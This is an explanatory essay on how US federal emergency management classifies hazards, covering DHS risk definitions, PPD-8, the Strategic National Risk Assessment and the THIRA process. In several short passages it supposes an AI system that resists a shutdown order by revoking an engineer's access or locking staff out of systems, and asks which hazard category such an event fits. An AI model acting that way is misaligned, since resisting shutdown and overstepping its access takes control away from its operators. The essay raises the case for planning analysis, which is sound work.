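# Natural, technological and human-caused hazards in US emergency management, and where an AI system acting against its operators would fit

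## How US emergency management came to sort hazards by cause

Emergency management is the public work of preparing for disasters, limiting their damage, responding when they happen and recovering afterwards. In the United States, the lead federal agency is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which has been part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) since 2003. Federal planners sort hazards by cause. Natural hazards result from acts of nature, such as earthquakes, hurricanes and pandemics. Technological hazards result from accidents or from failures of systems and structures, as when a dam gives way or a chemical tank leaks. Human-caused incidents result from an adversary's intentional actions, such as a bombing.

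The division of hazards into natural, technological and human-caused is fairly recent and not fully settled. In the 1990s FEMA counted nuclear attack and terrorism as technological hazards, and the federal statute on emergency preparedness still uses two groups instead of the planners' three.

### Risk, hazard and threat

In the second edition of its *Risk Lexicon*, DHS (2010) defined 123 terms so that its component agencies would use them consistently. It defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A flood that reaches a few basements every spring can therefore carry a risk comparable to that of a dam failure that might submerge a town once in several centuries.

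The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defines a hazard as a "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty". The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an earthquake, a badly maintained storage tank and a planned cyber attack all qualify. DHS also defines types of hazard by origin. A natural hazard comes from weather, environment or geology, an accidental hazard from "negligence, error, or unintended failure", and an intentional hazard from a deliberate action or plan.

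"Threat" is defined less consistently. The formal definition covers any natural or man-made occurrence, person, entity or action with the potential to do harm, which includes hurricanes. But in a note to the entry on hazards, DHS says that a threat is directed at something and a hazard is not, which would exclude them. In practice, officials mostly use "threat" for deliberate harm and write "threats and hazards" when they mean everything.

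Cause matters even when the harm is the same, partly because analysts estimate likelihood differently for different causes. In a DHS example, either a natural disaster or an attack could damage a system. DHS assumes a 20 percent chance of a natural disaster. For an attack to do damage, someone has to attempt it (5 percent), the guards have to fail to stop it (10 percent) and the security equipment has to fail too (30 percent). The chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percent. The chance of damage from either cause is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985) = 0.2012, still about 20 percent.

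The calculation is the same for both causes, but the inputs come from different sources. Analysts can usually take the figure for a natural disaster from records of past ones. The 5 percent for an attack is a judgment about what someone wants to do and is able to do. It may also depend on the damage itself, since an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose a target because of the harm that hitting it would do.

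DHS makes the same distinction using the terms "adaptive" and "non-adaptive" risks. Adaptive risks come from people, who can change their behavior in response to what defenders do. For example, a bomber may respond to a fence around one building by attacking the one next door. Non-adaptive risks come from natural and technological hazards, whose physical characteristics do not change in response. This scheme therefore groups a chemical leak with a tornado rather than a bombing, even though people built the tank that leaked.

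### One set of preparations for many causes

The "all-hazards" idea, that one set of preparations should serve many causes, runs counter to this sorting. A town with collapsed buildings needs search teams, hospital beds, shelter and working radios whether an earthquake or a bomb brought the buildings down. Preparing separately for each cause would be wasteful, and a town that prepared only for the disasters it expected would do badly in an unexpected one. The first principle in *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), from the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM), is that managers should take into account all hazards, phases, stakeholders and impacts.

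All-hazards planning has always allowed for differences in cause. A radiation release requires equipment that a flood does not, and a crime scene requires investigators. Emergency managers usually write one basic plan for all hazards and add annexes for the needs specific to particular causes.

### From civil defense to Presidential Policy Directive 8

For three decades after the Second World War, the federal government largely kept civil defense separate from natural disaster relief. Two laws dated 1950 established this division. The Federal Disaster Relief Act let the president send help to states after floods and storms, and the Federal Civil Defense Act dealt with preparing civilians for an enemy attack. President Jimmy Carter brought the programs together in 1979 by creating FEMA, and the administrator's message in FEMA's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency Publication 1* (2010)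 dates the agency's leading role in disaster response from that year.

Industrial accidents had not fit well into either program. By the 1990s planners were treating them as a separate subject, and FEMA's 1990s survey *Technological Hazards* opens with two from 1992. In April, water flooded old tunnels under Chicago's business district, shutting the subway and sending about 25,000 people home. In June, a derailed train spilled 30,000 gallons of benzene and other petroleum additives into the Nemadji River in Wisconsin, and the vapor cloud forced another 25,000 people to evacuate. FEMA concluded that a national hazard strategy could not address natural hazards alone, and acknowledged that some of the newer threats were hard to estimate because people had little experience with them.

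The survey used "technological" more broadly than a reader would expect now, to mean little more than "not natural". Its list of technological hazards included dam failures, building fires, hazardous materials, nuclear accidents, power failures and telecommunications failures, the last of which could result from "a performance failure of software". It also included "national security hazards", which covered missile attack, nuclear attack, civil disorder and terrorism.

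Even the boundary between natural and technological hazards was unclear. FEMA observed that natural events can set off technological ones, and that prolonged rain and flooding cause most dam failures. Officials often recorded a dam failure as a side effect of the storm. To classify such an event by cause, someone has to decide which of its causes to use.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, terrorism became a separate subject in emergency management. President George W. Bush issued a directive on national preparedness in December 2003. It still required an all-hazards goal, but the abstract in DHS's *Homeland Security Directive 8* lists terrorist attacks first, ahead of "major disasters, and other emergencies". FEMA's guide for local planners, *Integrating Manmade Hazards Into Mitigation Planning*, helped communities extend their existing plans to "terrorism and technological hazards".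 The guide listed these two separately, although both were man-made, so there were three groups including natural hazards.

Congress responded to Hurricane Katrina with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act requires the president to develop national preparedness policies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* (2011) explains. President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 8 on March 30, 2011, replacing Bush's. Obama's directive gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to write a national preparedness goal defining the "core capabilities" the country needs, which are activities it must be able to perform, such as mass care or cybersecurity. A description of the system for reaching the goal was due within 240 days, and a first progress report within a year.

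The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8* (2011) adopts the all-hazards compromise, with basic plans for all hazards and annexes for particular threats or scenarios. But its definitions still distinguish hazards by cause. The directive divides preparedness into prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, and it defines prevention as stopping an act of terrorism, so work to keep a dam from failing has to go under protection or mitigation.

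Accidents are also missing from the directive's list of the greatest risks: terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters. That is a little surprising less than a year after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which the Congressional Research Service included in its own opening list of hazards. The familiar three groups appear instead in FEMA's training material, where a course page titled *Presidential Policy Directive 8* describes the country as facing "natural, technological, and human-caused threats and hazards". The word "technological" appears nowhere in the directive, so the grouping owes more to the officials who carried out the directive than to its text.

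Those officials built two tools around the groups. The Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA) compared 23 kinds of national emergency by how often they might happen and how much harm they would do. Its public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (DHS, 2011), sorts the events into natural, technological/accidental and adversarial/human-caused, and reports that the results helped shape the core capabilities.

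States, territories, tribes and urban areas assess their own risks through FEMA's Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). DHS intended them to consider the events in the SNRA and add others.

According to the unclassified documentation, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), the DHS Office of Risk Management and Analysis carried out the SNRA in 2011, and FEMA, which people often credit with the assessment, coordinated it on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security. FEMA took over responsibility for the project in March 2014.

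### The statute's two groups

Congress had earlier sorted hazards more coarsely. Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, defines a hazard as an emergency or disaster resulting from either a natural disaster or "an accidental or man-caused event". This definition appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, and the wording in *§ 5195a. Definitions* was the same as of February 28, 2026.

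The definition dates from October 1994, when Congress added Title VI and repealed similar provisions in the part of the US Code on war and national defense. Title VI's civil defense origins are still visible in the measures it counts as emergency preparedness, which include building shelters, controlling lighting and "unexploded bomb reconnaissance".

This definition puts a chemical spill and a chemical attack in the same clause. Lawyers could argue over whether "accidental" and "man-caused" overlap, but the answer wouldn't affect whether something counts as a hazard. The definition applies only within its own part of the U.S. Code, and Congress sorted differently elsewhere. In the homeland security title, *6 USC 701* defines a catastrophic incident as a "natural disaster, act of terrorism, or other man-made disaster" with extraordinary effects. That wording lists terrorism separately and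 leaves accidents under "other man-made disaster."

The executive branch has since begun to revise its part of the scheme. *Executive Order 14239* (2025) put Presidential Policy Directive 8 under review, with instructions to "move away from an all-hazards approach". It also ordered a National Risk Register of "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, which does not obviously cover a dam that fails through neglect.

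In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property ..." (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). His definition does not mention hazards, whereas the 2007 IAEM definition centered on reducing communities' vulnerability to them.

### An AI system that works against its operators

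None of these lists has an entry for a goal-directed artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts against its operators. A goal-directed system chooses its actions to bring about some outcome and adjusts them when they fail. Its operators are the people or organization that deploy it and are entitled to direct it or shut it down. The system acts against them when it pursues an outcome by steps they have forbidden, or resists their attempts to correct or stop it. For example, a system that runs a company's servers might respond to an engineer's shutdown order by revoking the engineer's access and continuing its task.

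The event looks technological because a machine built for one purpose did something its owners never wanted, although nothing broke the way a dam breaks. But DHS groups technological hazards with those that do not change in reaction to countermeasures, and this system changed as soon as someone tried to turn it off. That reaction makes the event look adversarial, yet no outsider attacked the company, and the DHS definition of an adversary covers individuals, groups, organizations and governments, none of which describes the system. It is therefore unclear whether this kind of hazard fits a category that planners built for dam failures and chemical spills or belongs somewhere else.

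## The 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment

The SNRA was the US government's first attempt to measure hurricanes, dam failures and terrorist attacks on the same numerical scales. Analysts listed the kinds of event that worried them, estimated how often each one happens and how much harm it does, and multiplied the two numbers. The hard parts were deciding what belonged on the list and finding numbers for events that have rarely or never happened.

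Two accounts of the assessment are public. DHS released a short summary in December 2011. The much longer *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* is an unclassified rewrite of the classified technical report, available on a private website that hosts released government drafts. It warns that nobody had yet formally reviewed the method or the data, and that readers should treat all the findings as provisional.

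### The list of 23 events

Federal agencies and the intelligence community agreed on 23 "national-level events", meaning events that could test the whole country's preparedness. Nine were natural: earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, pandemic influenza, foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, and space weather (bursts of radiation and particles from the sun that can damage power grids).

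Ten of the events in the assessment were adversarial. Eight were attacks by a "hostile non-state actor" using an aircraft, an armed assault, explosives, a nuclear weapon, radioactive material, a chemical agent, a biological agent or contaminated food. The other two were cyber attacks, one against data and one against physical infrastructure, and their descriptions name no attacker.

Only four events were technological or accidental. All four descriptions in the DHS summary begin with the words "Accidental conditions":

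- **Food contamination:** a biological agent such as *Salmonella* gets into the food supply, puts at least 100 people in the hospital and requires a response in several states.
- **Toxic chemical release:** a large volume of a chemical that is poisonous to inhale escapes from a plant, a storage facility or a vehicle. It has to kill someone off the site, or kill someone anywhere while people nearby evacuate or shelter indoors.
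- **Dam failure:** a dam gives way and the flood kills at least one person.
- **Reactor accident:** damage to a nuclear reactor's core releases radiation. This event has no minimum level of harm.

Each of the four involves the escape of something physical, whether germs, gas, water or radiation. FEMA's 1990s survey had counted telecommunications failures, including those caused by faulty software, as technological hazards. The 2011 list includes no software failures that occur without an attacker, although participants suggested adding electric grid and transportation failures to later editions.

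The assessment covered only events with a distinct beginning and end and an explicit link to homeland security missions. It excluded drug trafficking and illegal immigration because they are ongoing. It also excluded cancer and car accidents, which lacked an explicit link to those missions, even though they can be a bigger risk to an individual American than many of the events it covered. Analysts also left out gradual trends such as demographic change, which DHS thought future assessments would need to include.

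DHS described the listed threats and hazards as "known", but they did not need to have happened before. The list included nuclear terrorism, although no terrorist has ever detonated a nuclear weapon, and foot-and-mouth disease, which has not broken out in the United States since 1929.

### How much harm counted

Analysts also set a minimum amount of harm for 11 of the 23 events. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire counted if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A cyber attack on data had to cost at least $1 billion. For some other events, the threshold was a number of deaths, injuries or hospitalizations. Analysts did not convert deaths into dollars to make the thresholds match.

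Analysts also set a much lower threshold for some attacks than for comparable accidents. They counted any successful terrorist release of a chemical or biological agent as a national-level event, even if nobody was hurt, because the psychological effect could be national. Accidental food poisoning counted only if it reached the threshold of a multistate outbreak with 100 hospitalizations. It kills about 3,000 Americans a year and puts 128,000 in the hospital, according to the government figures in *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011*, but almost all of those cases fall below the threshold, and the outbreaks that meet it account for only about seven deaths a year. The analysts excluded the rest because ordinary public health work already deals with them. The SNRA therefore measures exceptional events, and its figures can be far below the total harm that a hazard does.

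The threshold for counting an event affects the estimated risk less than one might expect, because risk is frequency multiplied by harm. The documentation gives an invented example of ten accidents in ten years, which kill 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 200 people. With a threshold of one death, there is one event a year with an average of 22.5 deaths, so the risk is 22.5 deaths a year. With a threshold of 100 deaths, only the last accident counts, which gives 0.1 events a year with 200 deaths each, and the risk falls only to 20 deaths a year.

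The example also shows a weakness of averages. Emergency managers in this imaginary place have to prepare for accidents that kill one person and for the accident that kills 200, but no accident kills the average of 22.5. Death tolls from real natural disasters also vary widely. About seven disasters a year meet the SNRA's criteria. The analysts' best estimate is that about 40 percent of them kill nobody, while one in a hundred kills 1,000 people or more.

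### Frequency times consequence

The assessment measured risk as "annualized loss", the number of events expected per year multiplied by the average harm per event. Analysts took frequencies mainly from historical records for natural and technological events and from expert judgment for adversarial ones. The table below gives annualized deaths, calculated from the best estimates in the data tables of *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011*.

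| Event | Category | Events per year | Deaths per event | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Natural | 0.033 | 250,000 | 8,250 |
| Earthquake | Natural | 0.27 | 370 | 100 |
| Hurricane | Natural | 1.9 | 26 | 49 |
| Flood | Natural | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Dam failure | Technological | 0.54 | 17 | 9 |
| Toxic chemical release | Technological | 1.6 | 5 | 8 |
| Food contamination | Technological | 0.64 | 11 | 7 |
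| Wildfire | Natural | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Reactor accident | Technological | 0.0093 | 230 | 2 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | Natural | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A toxic chemical release happens 1.6 times a year and kills five people on average, so the risk is 1.6 × 5 = 8 deaths a year. Floods happen four times a year and kill three people on average, so their risk is 12 deaths a year. A flu pandemic happens about once in 30 years but kills 250,000 people, so its risk is 0.033 × 250,000 = 8,250 deaths a year, more than 40 times the total for all the other events in the table.

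The pandemic figure does not match the documentation's description of the scenario. The documentation describes a moderate pandemic in which a quarter of the population falls ill and the death rate among the sick is similar to that of the 1968 Hong Kong flu, which it puts at less than 0.05 percent. But 250,000 deaths among the scenario's 77 million sick people is about 0.3 percent. At 0.05 percent, the pandemic would kill about 38,500 people, and the annualized figure would be roughly 1,300. That would still be several times the total for everything else, so the main result would not change.

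The smaller differences in the table mean much less. Analysts aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten, a reasonable target when the risks differ by factors of thousands. Floods, dam failures, chemical releases, food contamination, wildfires and reactor accidents all fall between 2 and 12 deaths a year, so the SNRA's estimates are too imprecise to rank them reliably. The ranges around the best estimates are also wide. For fatal dam failures, they run from one every six years to three a year, and from 1 to 170 deaths per failure.

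Together the four technological events account for about 26 deaths a year, but DHS cautioned against concluding that the category is minor. Where analysts relied on historical records, they may have missed rare but very severe events, and DHS thought this was most likely for technological hazards. A few decades without a terrible dam failure is weak evidence about how bad one could be, and the record of a technology that has existed for only a few years would be even weaker evidence.

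### Six kinds of harm

The assessment considered six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental impact. Analysts followed the National Research Council's advice to keep these separate. The council thought the science of risk could not yet support a single score covering both terrorism and natural disasters. The officials using the results had to decide, for example, how much a death should count against a lost home.

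The ranking of hazards depends on which type of harm is measured. Hurricanes cause about $5.7 billion each in direct losses and occur 1.9 times a year, for an annualized loss of roughly $11 billion. The annualized loss is about $5.6 billion for pandemic influenza and about $22 million for toxic chemical releases. Analysts had no economic estimates for dam failures and food contamination, which make up half of the technological category.

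Only the estimates of deaths, injuries and economic costs were reliable enough for this kind of multiplication. For social displacement, analysts estimated how many people would have to leave home for at least two days and plotted that number against each event's frequency. This measure treated a two-day evacuation and the permanent loss of a home as equivalent. Experts from the Environmental Protection Agency rated environmental impact on a four-step scale from minimal to high.

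Psychological distress had its own formula:

distressed people = *f* × (5 × deaths + injuries + ½ × displaced people)

The factor *f* runs from 1.0 for familiar events to 1.3 for unfamiliar or dreaded ones. For a chemical release with 5 deaths, 60 injuries, 255 displaced people and a factor of 1.1, the formula gives 1.1 × (25 + 60 + 127.5), or about 230 people. Dam failures got a factor of 1.0, and nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks got 1.3, so such an attack would score 30 percent higher than a dam failure with the same deaths, injuries and displacement. The experts DHS consulted urged caution about the whole measure.

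### What DHS published and what it kept secret

The main finding in the DHS summary is that "a wide range of threats and hazards pose a significant risk to the Nation", which DHS took as support for all-hazards planning. FEMA repeats the point in a training course page, *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), continued*. The finding is not very informative, because participants had chosen the 23 events that seemed to pose the greatest risk, so the analysis was unlikely to conclude that only a few of them mattered.

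The assessment also found that many of the events could happen more than once in ten years. Pandemic influenza carries by far the highest risk of death and illness among natural hazards and accidents, and hurricanes carry the highest risk of economic loss and displacement. Technological hazards could cause "extensive fatalities" and severe economic damage, and DHS thought they might become more likely as infrastructure ages. Toxic chemical releases rank near the top for environmental risk, alongside floods and hurricanes, because they do moderate damage and happen more than once a year.

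The assessment was meant to compare attacks with accidents and natural disasters, but the public cannot make that comparison because the government classified its frequency estimates for every adversarial event. It also classified the deaths, injuries and economic losses from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and restricted the equivalent figures for aircraft, armed and explosives attacks to official use. Some estimates of harm are public. A terrorist nuclear attack, for example, would displace about 2 million people, compared with 150,000 for a reactor accident. But nobody outside the government can calculate the risk of such an attack without an estimate of its frequency.

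That leaves ten events that the public can compare, eight with classified results, and five that analysts could not compare with the rest even in the classified analysis: the two cyber events, space weather, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions. Geologists had studied tsunamis and volcanoes in particular places, so the project team used one volcano, Mount Rainier, and one tsunami on the Oregon coast. The team did not manage to scale these up to the whole country, mostly for lack of time.

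Experts disagreed about the physical effects of space weather. A severe solar storm might destroy transformers in the electric grid and leave large areas without power for a long time. Some studies linked past transformer failures to solar storms, notably the storm of March 1989, but Department of Energy officials doubted that the storms were to blame. Past storms could not settle the disagreement, because the features that might make the modern grid vulnerable are fairly recent and have not been exposed to a very severe storm.

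Intelligence experts estimated how often large cyber events would happen, but analysts could not produce a usable range of consequences. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* gives several reasons: methods of attack and weak points keep changing, the people running a system often don't know what an intruder is looking for, private companies may not want to share data about their losses, and damage can spread from one system to others in ways that nobody understands well.

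The SNRA also covered only events with a clear start and finish, which excluded most cyber risk because it is a steady stream of small intrusions. An AI system acting against its operators would probably raise the same difficulties. It too would run on privately owned computers, and if it worked quietly for months, analysts would struggle to decide when the event began.

### The 2015 update

FEMA revised the assessment in May 2015, keeping the three categories and the basic method. According to FEMA's *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* (2015), participants checked whether their agencies had data that would change the 2011 findings and proposed new events. The group with numerical estimates grew to 24 events. It gained droughts, winter storms, tornadoes, physical attacks on the power grid and "transportation system failure", which covered only bridge collapses because no other data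 were available. Space weather moved into this group with a threshold of $1 billion.

A second list held twelve more events that FEMA considered relevant but could describe only in words. It included heat waves, antibiotic resistance and, five years after Deepwater Horizon, oil spills. It also included surges of migrants, which FEMA classed as technological/accidental because people cause them without intending harm. Cyber attack, now a single entry, was on this list too, and after four more years of work FEMA still had no numbers for it that could be compared with those for the other hazards.

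A third list had two entries, large urban fires and electric grid failures from natural or accidental causes. FEMA called these "cross-cutting" because each can be a disaster in its own right or a result of another one. The method requires events that do not overlap, and a hurricane that knocked out the grid would be counted twice if hurricanes and grid failures were both in the main table. Sorting by cause works poorly for a harm that many causes can produce, and FEMA dealt with this by leaving such events out of the comparison.

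The update also discussed climate change, an acknowledged exception to the entry rules because it has no beginning or end. Participants left several other subjects for a future edition, including terrorist drone attacks, electromagnetic pulse attacks, and interruptions to gas, water and telecommunications.

### What happened to the assessment

That future edition does not seem to have appeared, and even the 2015 one had little circulation. *SNRA FAQ* (2019), by the technical lead for the update, who had also worked on the original, describes the delays. DHS dissolved the office responsible while it was still writing up the 2011 results, which interrupted the peer review and shelved the project for three years. Classification also limited FEMA's use of the assessment. A main aim of the 2015 revision was to produce a version that state and local planners could read.

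FEMA then withheld that version. *FOIA appeal* (2017), the technical lead's challenge under the Freedom of Information Act, lists the withheld records, including the 26-page findings and a 452-page technical appendix. FEMA had found no security reason to withhold them and relied on an exemption for internal deliberations. The appeal's main argument was that FEMA had repeatedly cited the SNRA in public as the factual basis for its policies, including in the 2015 National Preparedness Goal, and could not also treat it as private advice. Whatever its legal merits, the complaint is fair, because planners could read that an objective assessment supported the national system but couldn't check it.

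Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, made its own request in September 2017 and later sued. During the lawsuit, PEER complained that it still did not know which agency held the current version. The dispute was still in court in December 2021, when the court issued its opinion in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). The 2015 findings, appendix and working papers are now on the same private site as the 2011 documentation, listed on an index page titled *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)*.

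No later assessment has clearly replaced the SNRA. The research organization RAND (2018) compared natural and man-made hazards for DHS, but the department commissioned that work in 2016 for its own strategic planning. The White House order of March 2025 gave officials 240 days, until November 2025, to produce the National Risk Register. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in its summary of the order, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* (2025), that the country had no single register serving as a national risk assessment, only partial tools such as a FEMA index of the communities most at risk from natural disasters.

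The White House followed the order with a national resilience strategy in 2026. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026) describes the strategy as shifting federal effort from preparing for every possible threat to focusing on the most significant risks. That approach depends on knowing which risks those are, and there is no clear sign that the government has published the register.

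## How the THIRA process uses the three categories

The SNRA compared emergencies for the country as a whole. FEMA introduced THIRA in 2012 for states, cities and other communities, which use it to estimate what they would have to do in their worst emergencies, such as how many people they would need to shelter, how many patients they would need to treat, and how quickly. The three categories help officials list hazards at the start but have little effect on the rest of the process.

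### Core capabilities and mission areas

According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, communities measure themselves against the 32 core capabilities in the National Preparedness Goal. These capabilities fall under five mission areas. Prevention includes forensics and attribution, which means finding out who carried out an attack. Protection includes cybersecurity. Mitigation includes long-term vulnerability reduction, such as updating building codes. Response includes search and rescue and mass care, which means shelter, food and water for people who have had to leave home. Recovery includes housing and economic recovery. Planning, operational coordination, and public information and warning belong to all five areas.

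In keeping with the all-hazards idea, most of these capabilities don't depend on what caused the emergency. A few do, such as identifying who carried out an attack, which applies only to human-caused incidents.

### The three steps

FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201*, now in its third edition (May 2018), divides the THIRA into three steps: identify the threats and hazards of concern, give them context, and establish capability targets. A FEMA training page, *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, lists the same steps.

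In step 1, officials list what could happen to their community, drawing on past experience, forecasts and the judgment of specialists. This is where the categories come in. The guide defines the three in a few words each, as the results of "acts of nature", of "accidents or the failures of systems and structures" and of "the intentional actions of an adversary". It also has a table of examples:

- **Natural:** earthquakes, floods, epidemics and space weather.
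- **Technological:** dam failures, releases of hazardous materials, train derailments and utility disruptions.
- **Human-caused:** active shooters, explosives attacks, and cyber attacks against data or infrastructure.

The technological examples include derailments and utility disruptions, which are not among the four accidents in the 2011 SNRA. The phrase "failures of systems" is broad enough to cover faulty software, but computers appear in the table only as targets of attacks.

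In step 2, officials turn each item on the list into a specific scenario. "Earthquake" might become a magnitude 7 earthquake on a weekday afternoon, with schools full. They then use FEMA's standard wording to estimate the scenario's impacts in numbers, such as how many people would need shelter or how many customers would lose power.

In step 3, officials set a target for each capability by filling in the blanks in a sentence FEMA wrote. For mass care, they state how many people they aim to shelter, how soon after the incident, and for how long. The target for long-term vulnerability reduction begins "Every (#) (time), (#) jurisdictions review their building codes". Identifying threats and hazards is itself a core capability, so the community also states how often it will do this and with how many partner organizations.

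### The Stakeholder Preparedness Review

A companion assessment, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR), compares the targets with what the community can do now. If a state aims to shelter 9,000 people and can shelter 6,000, it has a gap of 3,000. Officials then say whether the gap is in planning, organization, equipment, training or exercises, and how they intend to close it.

All states, territories, urban areas and tribes that receive preparedness grants from DHS must report annually, according to a Federal Register notice, FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2018). Under the third edition, communities complete the SPR every year but a full THIRA only every three years, starting in 2019. An "urban area" is a group of local governments that file together, according to Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues' *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (2024), an evaluation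 that FEMA commissioned from RAND.

### How the guide changed

The first edition, in 2012, had five steps. Officials listed hazards, gave them context, examined each core capability in light of them, set targets, and applied the results. The 2013 edition combined the middle steps, which left four, and asked communities to estimate the resources they would need to meet their targets. The 2018 edition cut the process to three steps, and its instructions for the SPR covered how to find and close gaps. Connecticut's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Guide*, a web page last updated in April 2020, still describes five steps.

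The more important change in 2018 was standard wording for targets. Before then, communities wrote their own, so one county might promise to shelter "all displaced residents" and its neighbor to open twelve shelters, and FEMA could not add the two together. Once every community reported a number of people and a number of hours, FEMA could total the targets for the whole country.

All three editions kept the three categories. But the standard wording made them matter less, because it describes effects, such as the number of people needing shelter, in the same way for a hurricane, a dam failure or a bombing.

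### Which hazards a community includes

A THIRA is meant to include only hazards that could realistically happen and would strain at least one core capability more than any other hazard would. Officials leave out hazards that don't meet both conditions, even serious ones.

Take an invented urban area on a river, with a water treatment works that stores chlorine. Its officials have six candidates and have estimated five impacts for each:

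| Hazard | Category | Need shelter | Must evacuate | Need decontamination | Need hospital care | Computer systems to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Natural | 9,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 10 |
| River flood | Natural | 6,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 200 | 5 |
| Pandemic | Natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Chlorine release | Technological | 500 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| Cyber attack | Human-caused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
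| Dam failure | Technological | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 150 | 4 |

The THIRA includes the five hazards that each have the highest figure in one column: the earthquake for shelter, the flood for evacuation, the chlorine release for decontamination, the pandemic for hospital care, and the cyber attack for computer systems. It leaves out the dam failure because the flood's figure is at least as high in every column.

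This makes sense if the aim is to work out how much capacity the community needs. An area that can evacuate 20,000 people in a flood can evacuate 15,000 below a broken dam. But a hazard's absence from a THIRA doesn't show that it is minor. In this example, one of the two technological hazards was left out because a natural one does the same kind of harm on a larger scale.

The choice of columns also affects which hazards make the list. If the officials had also counted people trapped by the water, the dam failure might have ranked worst and gone back on the list, because a dam can fail with almost no warning, while a river flood usually gives some.

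Likelihood matters much less in a THIRA than it did in the SNRA, where analysts multiplied frequency by harm. A THIRA treats a chlorine release that happens every ten years the same as one that happens every thousand years, provided officials think both are realistic. A community can therefore list an event that has never happened without estimating its frequency. Deciding which events are realistic is difficult, and the process leaves that to the community's judgment.

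Suppose an AI system running the area's servers resists a shutdown order and locks the staff out of 40 computer systems. Officials might well agree that this could happen, but they would leave it out because the cyber attack disables 60. The area would still have planned to restore enough systems. However, its staff would not have planned for an AI system that reacts to them as they work, because none of the five columns measures that.

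### What the category does after step 1

If investigators learn that the most likely cause of a chlorine release is sabotage rather than a corroded valve, the hazard's category changes from technological to human-caused. The decontamination and evacuation targets stay the same because 1,200 people still need decontamination and 8,000 still have to evacuate.

The new category would change the targets for a few capabilities, mostly in prevention and protection. Police would have a suspect to find, and the treatment works would need better locks as well as better valves. For most of the 32 capabilities, though, the category serves mainly as a reminder for officials in a hurricane state to think about train derailments and gunmen too. It works well enough for that, since forgetting an entire kind of hazard is a bigger mistake than filing a hazard under the wrong heading.

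A community could list an AI system acting against its operators as either "technological" or "human-caused" in its THIRA, with little effect on the numbers. The greater risk is that nobody would think to include it, since none of the examples in FEMA's table would bring it to mind.

### The 2019 National THIRA

In 2019 FEMA applied the method to the whole country. WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, traces the project to the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018 in its notice *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* (2019). In that act, Congress told FEMA to assess "capability gaps at each level" against set performance objectives.

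FEMA started with 59 threats and hazards and cut them to nine scenarios, which it described as natural and human-caused. The description doesn't mention technological hazards, but some of the nine could still have been technological, because people in the field sometimes use "human-caused" loosely. Barnosky and colleagues, for instance, count infrastructure failures among "human-caused threats" in their introduction, although most of them would be technological under FEMA's guide.

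The final nine may well include no accidents. The selection rule favors the largest event of each kind, and at the national scale very few accidents would strain shelters, hospitals or transport more than a great earthquake or a severe pandemic. The country has to plan for worse events than a train derailment, even though one can be the worst that a county has to plan for.

The national exercise also gave FEMA national targets to compare with the totals from communities. In the 2021 figures, the country fell furthest short in medical care and in recovering and storing bodies. Neither shortfall is specific to one category, since a pandemic, an earthquake or a nuclear attack could each produce more patients and more dead than the country can handle.

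### What communities list

According to FEMA, the hazards that communities reported as most likely to occur were, from 2019 to 2023, cyber attacks, pandemics, floods, earthquakes and active shooters. Cyber attacks ranked first every year. Cyber attacks and active shooters are human-caused hazards and the other three are natural, so none of the five is technological.

Most communities could include a technological hazard without any single type reaching the national top five, because these hazards depend heavily on what people have built nearby. One state may list a dam, another a chemical plant and a third a reactor. By contrast, almost every community has computers that could be attacked, and any community could have a pandemic.

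Communities also report which hazards would most stress their capabilities. Cyber attacks led this list from 2020 to 2022 but fell out of the top two in 2023, behind earthquakes and hurricanes. Four of the top five that year were natural hazards. The danger from cyber attacks probably didn't fall that much in a year, so the ranking may reflect changes in what worried officials, or in how they filled in the form, as much as changes in the hazards.

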